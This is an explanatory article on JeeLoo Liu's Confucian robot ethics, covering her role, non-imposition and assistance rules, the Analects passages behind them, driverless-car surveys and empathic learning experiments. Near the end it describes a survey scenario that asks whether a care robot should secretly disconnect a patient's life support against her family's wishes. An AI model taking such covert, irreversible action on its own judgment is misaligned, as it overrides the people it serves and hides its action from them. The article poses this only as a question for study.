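# Confucian robot ethics: loyalty, reciprocity and humaneness as rules for machines

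## Machine ethics and the three Confucian virtues

Confucian robot ethics attempts to give robots a moral code based on the teachings of Confucius, the Chinese thinker traditionally dated to 551–479 BCE. It is a small branch of machine ethics, the study of how machines should make moral choices. The best known proposal comes from JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, who presented three rules for robots in 2017 and published a version with seven in 2023. Each of the original three rests on one virtue: loyalty (*zhong*), reciprocity (*shu*) or humaneness (*ren*). A group at the Colorado School of Mines also draws on Confucian thought, but starts from the social roles that robots play among people.

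### Artificial moral agents

Machine ethics applies moral codes to machines themselves rather than to the engineers who build them. Liu (2023) takes this approach in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, which is about the artificial moral agent, a machine that makes morally significant choices by its own decision procedure. Engineers can already program a military drone to hold its fire when it detects civilians near the target, but in that case the programmer has settled the moral question in advance. An artificial moral agent would have to handle situations that no programmer foresaw and justify its actions by appeal to principles. Liu grants that robots lack the innate moral sentiments that Mencius, the most important early follower of Confucius, found in human beings, but she thinks a built-in moral code is enough to make a robot an artificial moral agent.

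Liu takes her account of how a machine could acquire an ethical code from a 2005 paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, which distinguishes three approaches. In top-down design, the engineer picks an ethical theory, works out what information and procedures a computer would need to apply it, and builds them in. The machine then deduces what to do in each case. In bottom-up design, the machine starts without a theory. It acts, experiences the consequences, receives rewards for conduct its designers want to encourage, and gradually forms its own code, much as a child does. Hybrid design combines the two.

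Allen and his co-authors doubted that learning alone would prepare a machine for the more complex dilemmas of daily life. Liu thinks that abstract principles alone would leave it unable to adapt. She therefore proposes a hybrid that combines some general principles in the initial design, a large databank of what virtuous people have done or would do, and a learning mechanism that lets the robot improve with practice. She works out only the principles in detail. She admits that assembling the databank would be daunting, and she doesn't address the algorithms, so an engineer would still have to turn her philosophical proposal into a system.

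The most famous top-down code comes from fiction. In his 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws in order of priority. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. Asimov later placed another law above all three, usually called the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. Liu contrasts her own rules with Asimov's laws, mainly because his leave a robot unable to choose when every available option harms someone.

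The more serious rivals to Liu's proposal are Kantian and utilitarian codes, which influenced most earlier work on artificial moral agents, according to *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019). Immanuel Kant held that one should act only on principles one could will as universal law, and never treat people merely as means. A robot following him would have to judge whether its choice could serve as a law for all robots. Liu thinks it would be unable to decide, because it would have neither human intuition nor a complete record of consequences to judge by. She also borrows an argument from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens that if moral agents must never be treated merely as means, then manufacturing one to serve us violates the code we install in it. A utilitarian robot would instead act too readily, sacrificing a person whenever that produced the greatest balance of benefit over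 harm, without the inhibitions that hold people back. Customers may not want such a robot either. In a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, participants approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers. Virtue ethics seemed to avoid these problems because it asks what a person of good character would do in the situation at hand. Liu also cites a 2019 argument by Naveen Govindarajulu and colleagues that stable character traits help to explain and predict conduct, so people might find a virtuous robot easier to understand and deal with. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the robot's traits being stable.

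### Three passages from the *Analects*

Liu's virtues come from the *Analects*, a collection of about five hundred short sayings and conversations of Confucius and his disciples, arranged in twenty books. Scholars cite it by book and passage, so 4.15 means the fifteenth passage of the fourth book. Eno's annotated translation, *The Analects of Confucius* (2015), describes the modern view that the text came together over two to three centuries and preserves little, if anything, that can be reliably taken as Confucius's own words. The text's moral ideal is the *junzi*, a word that originally meant a holder of power but in the *Analects* usually means a morally exemplary person. Translators render it as "gentleman" or, as Liu does, "superior person".

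In *Analects* 4.15, Confucius tells his disciple Zengzi that a single thread runs through his Way. After Confucius leaves, the other disciples ask what he meant, and Zengzi answers that the Master's Way is *zhong* (loyalty) and *shu* (reciprocity) and nothing more. Liu chose her first two virtues because of this exchange.

In passage 15.24, the disciple Zigong asks for one word to live by, and Confucius offers the second of these words, *shu*, which he explains as not imposing on others what you would not want yourself. Writers often call this the negative golden rule, because it covers what to refrain from doing to others, whereas the biblical version covers what to do. It is apparently hard to live up to. When Zigong says in 5.12 that he does not wish to do to others what he would not want them to do to him, Confucius tells him that he has not yet reached that level.

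*Ren* is the broadest of the virtues and the hardest to define. Liu cites a count by the translator Peimin Ni, who found the word 109 times in the *Analects* and 58 of its 499 passages devoted to the subject. Confucius varies his answer with the person asking. He tells one disciple that *ren* is loving people (12.22) and another that it is restraining oneself so as to act in keeping with ritual propriety (12.1). Eno remarks that the disciples keep pressing him for a definition and that he evades them. Liu considers 6.30 the most definitive statement. It says that the person of *ren*, wishing to be established, sees that others are established too, and wishing to succeed, sees that others succeed. She reads it together with 12.16, in which the *junzi* helps people to realise what is good in them but not what is bad. She therefore takes *ren* to mean helping others to become better people.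 Liu translates the word as "humanity", and others use "benevolence". "Humaneness" avoids confusion with Asimov's Zeroth Law, where "humanity" means the human species.

### What *zhong* and *shu* mean

Dictionaries usually translate *zhong* as "loyalty", and Van Norden (2002), in *The Dao of Kongzi*, thinks this is right for the *Analects*. D. C. Lau preferred "doing one's best", and Wing-tsit Chan chose "conscientiousness". Goldin (2008), in *When Zhong 忠 Does Not Mean “Loyalty”*, rejects all three as general translations for early texts. He suspects that Lau and Chan were following a medieval gloss, "making the most of oneself", written many centuries after Confucius. He proposes "being honest with oneself in dealing with others". On his reading, *shu* asks me to put myself in your place, and *zhong* is the self-scrutiny that keeps me from persuading myself that whatever suits me must suit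 you as well. Sung, in *Zhong in the Analects with Insights into Loyalty*, examined the sixteen passages that use the word and found that it concerns dealings with people in general, often in the form of frank advice that the other person may not want to hear.

Liu keeps the word "loyalty" for *zhong* but uses it to mean faithfulness to a role and its duties rather than devotion to any particular person.

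In *Analects* 5.19, Confucius applies the word *zhong* to Ziwen, who was three times made prime minister without showing joy and three times dismissed without showing resentment, and who always briefed his successor. Liu takes this to mean that Ziwen was loyal to the office whether or not he held it, and Eno does list office among the things to which one can be *zhong*. Goldin thinks Ziwen refused to let his own disappointment spoil his treatment of a successor who had done him no wrong, while Sung thinks he was focused on the interest of the state. The story fits all these readings about equally well. Passage 1.4 is harder for Liu to explain, since Zengzi asks himself every day whether he has failed to be *zhong* when planning on behalf of others, and the passage does not mention an office. Sung also sees hardly any evidence that *zhong* concerns doing things, which, if correct, would weaken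 the basis for a rule about carrying out tasks. But Liu can point to 12.14, where Confucius advises a student of government to conduct its affairs with *zhong*. Her reading is a defensible choice among several, and it is the one that suits a machine built for a job.

Loyalty (*zhong*) is not a demand for obedience. Liu cites *Analects* 14.7 to show that a loyal minister advises the ruler. Goldin points out that even in later centuries, when the word came to mean loyalty to one's lord, acting in the lord's best interest could mean openly remonstrating with him.

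Scholars disagree less about *shu*. Van Norden and Liu both translate it as "reciprocity" (Liu used "empathy" in earlier work), Lau as "using oneself as a measure to gauge others", and Chan as "altruism". For robots, the important question is whether *shu* only forbids harmful treatment or also requires help. Goldin connects 15.24 with the end of 6.30, where Confucius calls taking oneself as an analogy the method of *ren*, and concludes that *shu* means acting toward others as one imagines they would desire, which would include helping them. Liu limits *shu* to the prohibition and puts helping others under *ren* as a separate rule, whereas Goldin reads the two as one continuous train of thought.

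Some scholars also doubt that the "single thread" passage, 4.15, belongs in the *Analects*. Van Norden argues that somebody inserted it long after Confucius died. One of its phrases is awkward in this passage, though it reads naturally in 15.3. It would be strange, too, for Confucius to give a riddle to Zengzi, a younger disciple whom the *Analects* elsewhere describes as stupid, and leave without checking that he had understood. Eno also suspects that the passage is a late addition, shaped by Zengzi's followers. Van Norden says that without 4.15, nobody would have thought *zhong* and *shu* were the key to Confucius, rather than two important values among several.

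Doubt about who wrote the passage weakens Liu's reason for picking loyalty (*zhong*) and reciprocity (*shu*), but not necessarily the rules themselves. A rule can be good whoever wrote the passage behind it, and Liu openly calls her conversion of the *Analects* into rules a "liberal interpretation". The five virtues that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* lists as most central to the *Analects* include neither *zhong* nor *shu*. They are benevolence (its word for *ren*), righteousness, ritual propriety, wisdom and trustworthiness.

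### From three rules to seven

In 2017, Liu presented her paper, which contained three rules for robots, at a conference on the classics and modernity at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The role rule, from *zhong*, requires a robot to fulfil its assigned role above all. The non-imposition rule, from *shu*, requires it to avoid inflicting what people least want when it has another option. The assistance rule, from *ren*, requires it to help people improve morally and to refuse to help them do wrong. A Chinese translation of the paper followed in 2018, according to *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯, 2022), a Japanese survey of Chinese research on AI ethics.

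The first responses were favorable. In May 2019 Zhu and colleagues quoted the three rules in full and said that the rules integrated the main elements of Confucian ethics well. They themselves started from role ethics, the view that duties come from a person's or robot's roles and relationships, and had already begun to test how a robot should turn down an improper command. Liu received a fellowship for the project the same year, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *JeeLoo Liu*. *The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) then extended the Colorado group's approach to how a robot should reason, speak and act.

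The Chinese critics were harsher. According to 侯's summary of two papers from 2020, Wu Tongli accused Liu of reducing rich virtues to norms, and Fang Xudong thought a robot that puts its role first could become indifferent to morality.

Liu continued this work in a 2022 conference paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics*. Her *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project* also asked the public what a robot should do when virtues such as loyalty and humaneness conflict, with cases that included assisted suicide and the order in which to rescue victims. Her 2023 chapter expands the list to seven rules. The four new ones cover trustworthiness, righteousness, humility and respect, which brings the list much closer to the encyclopedia's five virtues. The original three rules keep their wording, though the assistance rule moves from third place to seventh.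 Wu and Fang were writing about the 2017 version, but their objections to those three rules apply equally to the 2023 version.

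## Loyalty as the first rule: a robot fulfils its assigned role

Both the 2017 and 2023 versions begin with the rule that a robot "must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role". Liu derives it from a few sayings about ministers and officials. Most of the problems with the rule arise when she extends these sayings from human offices to a robot's assigned role.

### From the loyal minister to the role rule

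In *Analects* 3.19, Confucius tells Duke Ding of Lu that a ruler should employ ministers with ritual propriety and that ministers should serve the ruler with loyalty. Liu interprets this loyalty as more than devotion to a person, reading the passage alongside 14.7, on offering counsel, and 5.19, on Ziwen, the prime minister who briefed his successors. Ziwen would have had little reason to brief them if he had been devoted only to his master or his own career. In 13.19 Confucius recommends loyalty in dealings with others. Liu takes "others" to include friends and strangers, so this loyalty cannot be just the devotion a retainer owes a lord.

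Liu infers that people owe loyalty to the roles they play. In her 2006 introduction to Chinese philosophy, which she quotes in the 2023 chapter, she wrote that a social role is "also a moral assignment". The role brings obligations, and the loyal person meets them.

The idea that a robot should also stay within its role comes from two other sayings. In *Analects* 8.14, Confucius advises people who do not hold a post to keep out of its business. In the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle, he remarks that guarding the Way is not as good as guarding one's station, which is surprising because he devoted his life to the Way. Liu cites the philosopher Kam-por Yu's explanation that the Way is the higher goal but comes about through many people each fulfilling their own role, so not everyone should aim at it directly. The story behind the remark, which Liu doesn't retell, fits her reading well. A ruler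 out hunting summons his gamekeeper by signalling with a bow. The gamekeeper stays where he is, because the proper signal for a gamekeeper is a leather cap. Confucius approves of him for following the rules of his office even though this meant disobeying the ruler.

However, neither of these sayings contains the word *zhong*. The passages that do contain it are about serving well and sincerely, not about keeping to one's own post, and Liu's rule needs both ideas. Passage 8.14 is also narrower than her use of it, since it concerns the business of government and not what a bystander may do in an emergency. None of the passages has an equivalent of the word "assigned". A minister's duties came from a ritual tradition that also bound the ruler, whereas a robot's duties come from whoever writes its specification.

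Liu's reason for putting this rule first has more to do with safety than with the *Analects*. She argues that because artificial intelligence has "potential superpower", designers should make it "role-specific and not omnipotent". She thinks trying to build the "universal robot" of *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", would be a mistake. She concedes that the rule looks trivial, since people build machines to carry out tasks anyway. It matters when something happens that the programmers did not foresee and the machine has to make a judgement call. Liu's robot would then work out what its job required and leave the rest to others, whereas a utilitarian robot would work out which action was best for everyone.

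### The care robot and the car

The first of Liu's two examples is a robot that provides health care. It should be loyal to that role, so it should not judge whether a patient's life is worth keeping, or help carry out euthanasia for a patient who wants it.

Few people would want a nursing robot to judge for itself whose life is worth saving, and the first half of the example keeps that decision away from it. The second half has the robot refuse every request for euthanasia, which is a definite policy that doesn't follow from the role of "health care" alone. In the Netherlands, doctors may lawfully end a patient's life under strict conditions, and some regard this as part of caring for the patient. Somebody therefore has to write the refusal into the robot's job description, and the robot is loyal by following it. Liu may recognise this, since her later survey asked the public about robot-assisted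 suicide.

The second example is a self-driving car. Liu imagines a future Tesla whose overriding principle is to avoid harming more people than necessary. A school bus full of children loses control and is about to hit it. The Tesla cannot stop in time, but it could swerve into the median, putting its own driver at risk. A car built on the role rule would not swerve, because its duty is "to ensure safe driving for its driver". It ought not to sacrifice that driver by hitting a tree, whether to prevent a disaster for a school bus or to save several pedestrians. According to 侯, the 2017 paper contains the same verdict, and Liu counts it as an advantage over utilitarian cars.

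Here too, Liu's result depends on how she words the role, in this case on the phrase "for its driver". A human chauffeur has a duty to his passenger, but he also has duties to everyone else on the road, and no one would call him disloyal to his job for taking those seriously. If the car's role were "drive safely", with no mention of whom it should keep safe, the role rule would not determine what it should do about the bus.

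### What car buyers want

Liu supports her verdict with surveys about this kind of car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six surveys with a total of 1,928 American participants. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but in the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

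In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing ten or twenty pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative. Even the people who imagined a family member beside them rated the sacrifice as the more moral choice, on average. In the fourth survey, 267 participants divided 100 points among different programs. The program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

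A law requiring such sacrifices did not appeal to them either. In the sixth survey, with 393 participants, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for a car without such regulation and 21 for a car with it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Most people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each has a reason to ride in one that doesn't. A law could solve the problem, but it might also put people off driverless cars, and the accidents human drivers went on causing could then kill more people than the law saved.

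The questions were hypothetical, respondents earned 25 cents for answering them, and the researchers warned that opinion on such a new subject could change. A 2017 commentary, also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that incomplete scenarios and the wording of the purchase questions may have shaped the answers.

Later surveys found the same tension, though not always as strongly. In 2019 Morita and Managi, in *Causes of Social Dilemma*, put similar questions to 14,829 people in Japan with at least some interest in buying a driverless car. They concluded that the dilemma exists there too, but their figures suggest a milder one. The average likelihood of buying was 39 for the car that minimises deaths and 42 for the one that protects its passengers. About 37% of respondents preferred to buy the protective car, 32% preferred the other, and the rest rated them equally.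 More worryingly, the more respondents expected driverless cars to reduce accidents, the more moral they thought it was to swerve, and the less they favored buying the car that would do so. If that pattern holds, better cars won't resolve the dilemma.

What people want from driverless cars also differs between countries. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). Most of the British respondents wanted to buy cars that would save the most lives or save their own family. The Japanese respondents preferred cars that would save pedestrians, the opposite of what Liu's car does.

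*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023), a Chinese survey of 460 people, found that only 41.5% would buy a car that put its owner first, about the same as the 44.1% who would buy one that sacrificed the few to save the many. But 77.4% would buy a "hybrid", which protects its owner against pedestrians and saves the greater number when only pedestrians are in danger. Faced with one owner and five pedestrians, the hybrid and the owner-first car do the same thing. Far more respondents accepted this behaviour under one description than under the other, so neither figure is strong evidence of whether people want a car that is loyal to its owner.

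The role rule gives buyers a car that many of them would rather own, but it does nothing for pedestrians or for the 76% who think that such a car does the wrong thing. It also leaves the dilemma unresolved. Each person has a reason to want protection that makes everyone worse off when all of them have it, and if every car followed Liu's rule, every car would offer that protection. Liu sides with the occupants, as did Mercedes-Benz when it announced that its cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of other road users', according to *All things equal*, a 2025 study of experts on driverless cars. The study attributes the company's choice to commercial interest, since a car that might sacrifice its customers would be harder to sell.

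A better argument for that side appears in the same study. If people will only buy cars that protect them, and those cars crash far less often than human drivers, then selling them may save the most lives overall. This could well be true, but it is a utilitarian argument. A designer could accept it and still build a car that never weighs lives itself. Saving the most lives would then justify the car's role, and loyalty would only explain why the car keeps to it.

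### The child at the well

Fang Xudong raised two objections to the role rule in a 2020 article in the journal *Chinese Medical Ethics*, which 侯 summarises. The first is that a robot which puts its role above everything else may become indifferent to morality. Confucians praise people who act from humaneness (*ren*) or conscience. In the classic illustration, Mencius argued that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted the parents' gratitude or the neighbors' praise. The onlooker has no relevant role, which makes the example awkward for Liu.

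Under the three rules of 2017, a delivery robot that passes a toddler at the edge of the well has no duty to save the child. Its job is to deliver parcels, so the role rule gives it no reason to stop, and perhaps a reason to keep going. The non-imposition rule forbids it to inflict harm, but the robot did not put the child in danger. The assistance rule is about helping people improve morally, and Liu explains that the robot helps only when a human explicitly asks or orders it to, which the toddler does not do.

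Liu holds that a robot with no role in a trolley accident should do nothing, but she defends inaction only where acting and not acting both lead to harm. Pulling a child back from a well harms nobody, so her defence of inaction doesn't imply that a delivery robot should roll past. Her 2023 version also includes a rule, based on righteousness, that requires the robot to make the decision most appropriate to the situation, and rescuing the child would surely qualify. But the role still comes first, so a robot with an urgent parcel might face a conflict between delivering it and saving the child.

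The best reply to Fang is to make rescue part of the robot's role. Liu can accept this on her own principles, because she defines a role as something that brings moral obligations with it. Ordinary jobs work this way, and a postman who drops his bag to pull a child out of danger has not failed in his duty. Designers could give every robot, whatever its job, a small set of emergency duties: stop, call for help, and step in when it can do so safely. The list should be short, because a robot that intervened whenever it thought somebody was in danger would often interfere with people who were safe, such as children playing in a swimming pool. These duties would deal with the case of the well and still keep powerful machines from running other people's affairs. This reply concedes to Fang that compassion is the reason for adding the duties and that loyalty only ensures the robot carries them out,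 but the concession seems worth making.

A Confucian robot may also speak up about right and wrong while it does its job. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) drew on Confucian ethics to argue that a robot that can talk should object when people propose to violate shared moral norms, and should even rebuke them when doing so is impolite. This answers part of the charge of indifference, but speaking up would not get the child out of the well.

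Fang's second objection, as 侯 summarises it, is that the role rule would reduce AI to a mere machine. To stop AI from acting on its own idea of what is right, designers would have to keep its intelligence extremely low.

This confuses how much a machine may decide with how cleverly it decides. An anaesthetist has a narrow role but needs a great deal of judgement to fill it. The assistance rule also requires the robot to turn down requests that would further wrongdoing, which a simple machine could not recognise. Liu, too, describes a more capable machine. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) quotes a 2022 paper in which Liu wrote that programmers can set up an environment where a machine learns to act in ethically permissible ways.

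A more Confucian form of the objection is harder to answer. The saying in Di Toro's title, *Analects* 2.12, is that the *junzi* is not a *qi* (a vessel or tool made for one particular use). Di Toro takes it to imply that AI needs moral instruction if people and machines are to live in harmony. It also bears on the role rule, because a robot made for one assigned function is a nearly perfect example of a *qi*. Yet Liu ends her 2023 chapter by recommending Confucian ethics over other virtue ethics because it aims to cultivate "superior" beings, and she wants robots to be morally better than we are. Perhaps we should want robots to be good tools, but in that case the *junzi* is the wrong model for them.

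### Who writes the role

Much therefore depends on who describes the robot's job. For a self-driving car, this could be the manufacturer, the buyer or the state, for example. Mercedes-Benz has shown what it might look like for a manufacturer to write the role. Buyers may prefer to choose for themselves: Takaguchi and colleagues found that people in both Britain and Japan were more willing to buy a driverless car if they could pick its ethical setting than if everyone had to have the same one. On the state's role, the same paper cites a report in which the German Ethics Commission concluded that driverless cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save their occupants. A car could be loyal to its role under any of these arrangements, but it would treat the same pedestrians differently in each.

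In *Analects* 3.19, Confucius instructs both the duke and his ministers. Liu adopts only the instructions for ministers. Her rules bind the robot but not the person who assigns its role.

Her default is for the robot to stay out of any matter its role doesn't cover, in the spirit of 8.14. For a powerful machine this is often sensible. But job descriptions often fail to cover everyday situations too, not just emergencies like the one at the well. An elderly patient might tell her care robot that her son has been taking her money, and beg it not to tell anyone. The robot could decide that this falls outside health care and carry on with the medication, or that looking after her includes protecting her from her son. To choose, it has to think about what its role is for, which requires the sort of independent judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

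A more serious problem is that the wording of the role rule does not exclude a robot whose assigned job is to torture prisoners. Liu has two possible replies. First, she defines a role as a moral assignment, so a torturer's post would carry no real obligations for the robot to be loyal to. She cites *Analects* 12.10, which gives this some support, since Confucius there tells a student to hold fast to loyalty and trustworthiness and move toward what is right. Second, the assistance rule also requires the robot to refuse help with immoral projects. She makes the duty to help give way to the first two rules but attaches no such condition to the duty to refuse. However, the words "first and foremost" suggest that the assigned role takes priority, and Liu's later survey listed obedience against righteousness among the conflicts on which she wanted the public's opinion. She could remove the ambiguity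 by requiring robots to fulfil only legitimate roles, but then someone would have to decide which roles are legitimate before the robot starts work, and loyalty would not help them decide.

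## Reciprocity as a rule against imposing what people least want

Liu's non-imposition rule limits how a robot may treat people while it does its job, which the role rule doesn't settle. In both the 2017 and 2023 versions, it forbids a robot from inflicting "the highest displeasure or the lowest preference" on people when the robot has other options.

### Why Liu prefers the negative golden rule

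Liu thinks the negative golden rule of *Analects* 15.24 is better than the positive one. One reason is that people agree more about what they don't want than about what they do. Hardly anyone wants to be humiliated, robbed, hurt or deprived of their freedom. The other is that the positive rule encourages people to press their own tastes on others. Someone who would love a surprise party might follow the positive rule and throw one for a friend who dreads them, but the negative rule gives him no reason to.

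The negative rule gives a host no reason to throw a surprise party, but it gives him no reason to avoid one either. He would be happy to be surprised himself, so he finds nothing against the party when he consults his own dislikes. The rule therefore fails to protect people from anything the agent doesn't mind. It can also deprive them of things they want. A nurse whose religion forbids blood transfusions would, if she applied the rule strictly, withhold blood from a patient who wanted it.

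*Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) traces this kind of mistake to the golden rule's assumption that other people want what we want. The paper discusses the positive version of the rule, but the negative version relies on the same assumption. Liu's first reason is a good one for preferring the negative version, because the assumption is safer for injuries than for parties. But the negative version still doesn't stop people from imposing their own preferences.

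### Putnam's machine

People who practice *shu* consult their own desires to work out what others would hate. Liu points out that a robot cannot do this because it has no desires. She proposes programming it with a scale of human preferences, so that it assigns one negative value to harming people and another to damaging itself. She bases this on the "preference function" that the philosopher Hilary Putnam described in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967).

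Putnam was writing about pain, not ethics. Some philosophers held that pain was a physical and chemical state of the brain, which Putnam found implausible. Octopuses certainly feel pain, so the theory would require their brains to share the relevant state with those of mammals and reptiles. He suggested that pain is instead a functional state of the whole organism, which depends on how its inputs, internal states and behavior are connected, not on what it is made of. He pictured the organism as an automaton with a table that gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of internal state and sensory input.

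On Putnam's account, an automaton capable of pain would need something like a preference function, which gives outcomes values, or "at least a preference partial ordering", which may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. It would also need an inductive logic (an ability to learn from experience) and pain sensors that normally signal damage to its body or dangerous temperatures and pressures. Its preference function would give those signals a high disvalue. Putnam admitted that this was vague and called the task of working it out in detail "Utopian".

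Liu adopts all of Putnam's design. In a care robot, the preference ordering might rank a broken hip as far worse than a cold dinner, and the inductive logic might let the robot learn that one patient hates being lifted without warning. But Putnam's design concerns only the machine's own condition. Its sensors detect damage to the machine, and a robot that grips a patient's arm too hard may not be damaged. Liu's robot therefore needs some other way to detect harm to people. It also needs a scale of how bad that harm is for them, because Putnam provides the form of a ranking but doesn't specify its contents.

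Putnam hypothesised that the right kind of functional organisation makes something capable of feeling pain. If he was right, a robot that fully met his specification might suffer, and it would then have aversions of its own to consult. Liu can avoid this by using the function she borrows from Putnam only as a record of what people dislike, which is all her rule requires.

### Whether this is still *shu*

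Liu describes *shu* as a way of dealing with people that involves "psychological preparedness", and in *Analects* 6.30 Confucius recommends taking oneself as an analogy. But a robot that looks up a disvalue does not compare itself with anyone. Wu Tongli objected, in 侯's summary, that Liu had turned *shu* into a list of forbidden acts.

How much the robot loses depends on what the comparison is for. An accurate scale is better than introspection for finding out what other people would hate. The comparison also restrains selfishness, for example when someone tempted to jump a queue remembers resenting people who do, but a robot with no interests of its own has no such temptation. The loss is more serious in unfamiliar cases. A person can recognise a new kind of humiliation by imagining suffering it, whereas Liu's robot has to extrapolate from the entries it already has.

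Some engineers have kept the self-comparison. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot that shares a small grid with a cat. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in operation, and from this it learns how good each situation is for itself. It also imagines trading places with the cat and estimates, by its own standards, how good the cat's position would be. It then acts on a weighted average:

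β × (value of its own position) + (1 − β) × (value of the cat's position)

The weight β measures selfishness, and at 1 the robot ignores the cat's interests. As the researchers lowered β, the robot harmed the cat less often, but it learned more slowly and survived less well. The cat was the only danger on the grid, so a robot that got rid of it was safer. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming it.

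The researchers also trained an ordinary robot with a fixed penalty of 100 points for harming the cat, and this reduced the harm too. The penalty is in effect Liu's scale with a single entry. The penalty could replace the imagined exchange of places in this simple world, but only because somebody had thought of the cat in advance.

A later experiment drew on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, the eleventh-century historian and Confucian scholar, who is said to have smashed a large water vat as a boy to save a child who had fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, built a grid with vats, a goal and sometimes a trapped person. Their agent earns one point for reaching the goal and loses a hundredth of a point per step. It gets no reward from the environment for rescuing people or sparing vats. But the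 agent can get stuck in a vat itself, and it uses that experience to judge the trapped person's situation. Its internal motivation combines this judgement with a penalty for side effects, which discourages it from smashing vats needlessly.

In all four layouts with a trapped person, the trained agent rescued the person more than 99% of the time. When the researchers removed the empathy term and kept the penalty for side effects, the rescue rate fell below 1%. In one layout the agent took a longer route to break fewer empty vats. An agent using the earlier empathic method did poorly whenever a rescue required a detour.

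A machine without feelings can use something like the self-comparison in *shu*, but only for harms that can happen to it. A robot can get stuck, for example, but it can't be robbed of a keepsake or humiliated in front of its children. Liu's examples of what people do not want include theft and humiliation, so she does need the scale for those. The 2025 agent also does more than her rule requires, because it rescues people as well as not harming them. This fits Goldin's reading of *shu*, which includes helping, better than Liu's.

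### The largest harm or the total harm

Liu gives no formula for the rule, but an engineer would need one. Let d(i,a) be the disvalue of action a for person i, with 0 for something the person does not mind and higher numbers for worse outcomes. The robot could compare actions by the worst thing each does to any one person, and choose the action for which this is smallest:

minimise the largest d(i,a) over all persons i

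Or it could add up the disvalues for everyone affected and choose the action with the smallest total:

minimise d(1,a) + d(2,a) + … + d(n,a)

In an invented example, a robot runs a care home during a power cut. It can leave one resident without heating all night, at a disvalue of 8, or leave ten residents without it for most of the night, at a disvalue of 7 each.

| | One resident, all night | Ten residents, most of the night | Robot's choice |
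|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single disvalue | 8 | 7 | ten residents |
| Total disvalue | 8 | 70 | one resident |

Taken literally, Liu's rule is weaker than either formula because it forbids only the worst option. If three actions have largest disvalues of 9, 8 and 2, the robot must avoid the first but may still choose the second. To rule out the second, the robot has to apply the rule again, since 8 is now the worst remaining disvalue and another option is still available. Repeating this until one action is left gives the same answer as minimising the largest disvalue.

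The wording therefore favors minimising the largest disvalue to any one person, though Liu never says which reading she means. Some of her other remarks support this reading too. She says the rule would protect people from robots that deliberately sacrifice someone for a greater good, and in a 2022 paper that Di Toro quotes, she calls maximising utility a "dangerous model" for robots. But she also wants a robot driver of a runaway trolley to cause "the least harm possible", which sounds like the smallest total harm. Minimising the largest disvalue cannot produce that verdict, because the worst outcome for any one person is death whether one person dies or five.

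Both readings have unwelcome results. If a death counts as 1,000 and a minor irritation as 0.1, a robot that minimises the total should let one person die to spare 10,001 people the irritation. Liu wants to keep robots from making this kind of calculation. A robot that minimises the largest disvalue would impose a disvalue of 7 on a million people to spare one person a disvalue of 8. A reasonable compromise is to compare the largest disvalues first and count people only when these are equal. The trolley driver could then save the five, and no number of irritations would outweigh a death. But the care-home robot would still turn off the heating for ten people instead of one.

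### Whose preferences, and on what scale

Liu writes of "the scale of human preferences" as if one scale would do for everyone. One scale would nearly do for broken bones, but not for blood transfusions. Most patients who need a transfusion hardly object to it, while a Jehovah's Witness may regard it as one of the worst things anyone could do to her. A robot using the average would override her, although she is the person the rule is supposed to protect. The robot needs a separate scale for each person. It could start from common defaults and use Putnam's inductive logic to correct them as it learns more about that person.

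The designers would also have to decide whether everyone's disvalue counts equally, as both formulas assume. *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* reports survey results that support partiality towards family members, and suggests that this matters for the design of moral algorithms. A car could give extra weight to its owner's daughter. Liu would probably reject this. She leaves filial piety out of her code partly because an exclusive attachment between a robot and its maker or adoptive parent could endanger society.

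In March 2022, Liu launched her own survey to collect opinions with Yu Bai, a computer engineer. California State University, Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots* describes it as a source of training data for robots in health care and disaster response. The survey has 60 scenarios in four sets and is available in English, Spanish and Chinese. Anyone could take part, and Liu asked readers to pass it on to students, friends and family. Because the respondents were self-selected, their answers may not represent the wider public.

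A bigger difficulty is that the survey measures opinions about what a robot should do, whereas d(i,a) represents how bad an outcome is for a particular person. In one scenario from California State University, Fullerton, an 83-year-old woman is in a vegetative state after a stroke. She had often told her care robot that she would never want to be kept alive on a ventilator, but her husband and children want her kept on life support. Respondents' views on whether the robot should secretly disconnect her would not show how bad each outcome is for her or her husband. The survey is still relevant to the choice between the two formulas, because it includes a question about whether the number of lives alone should decide whom a robot rescues first.

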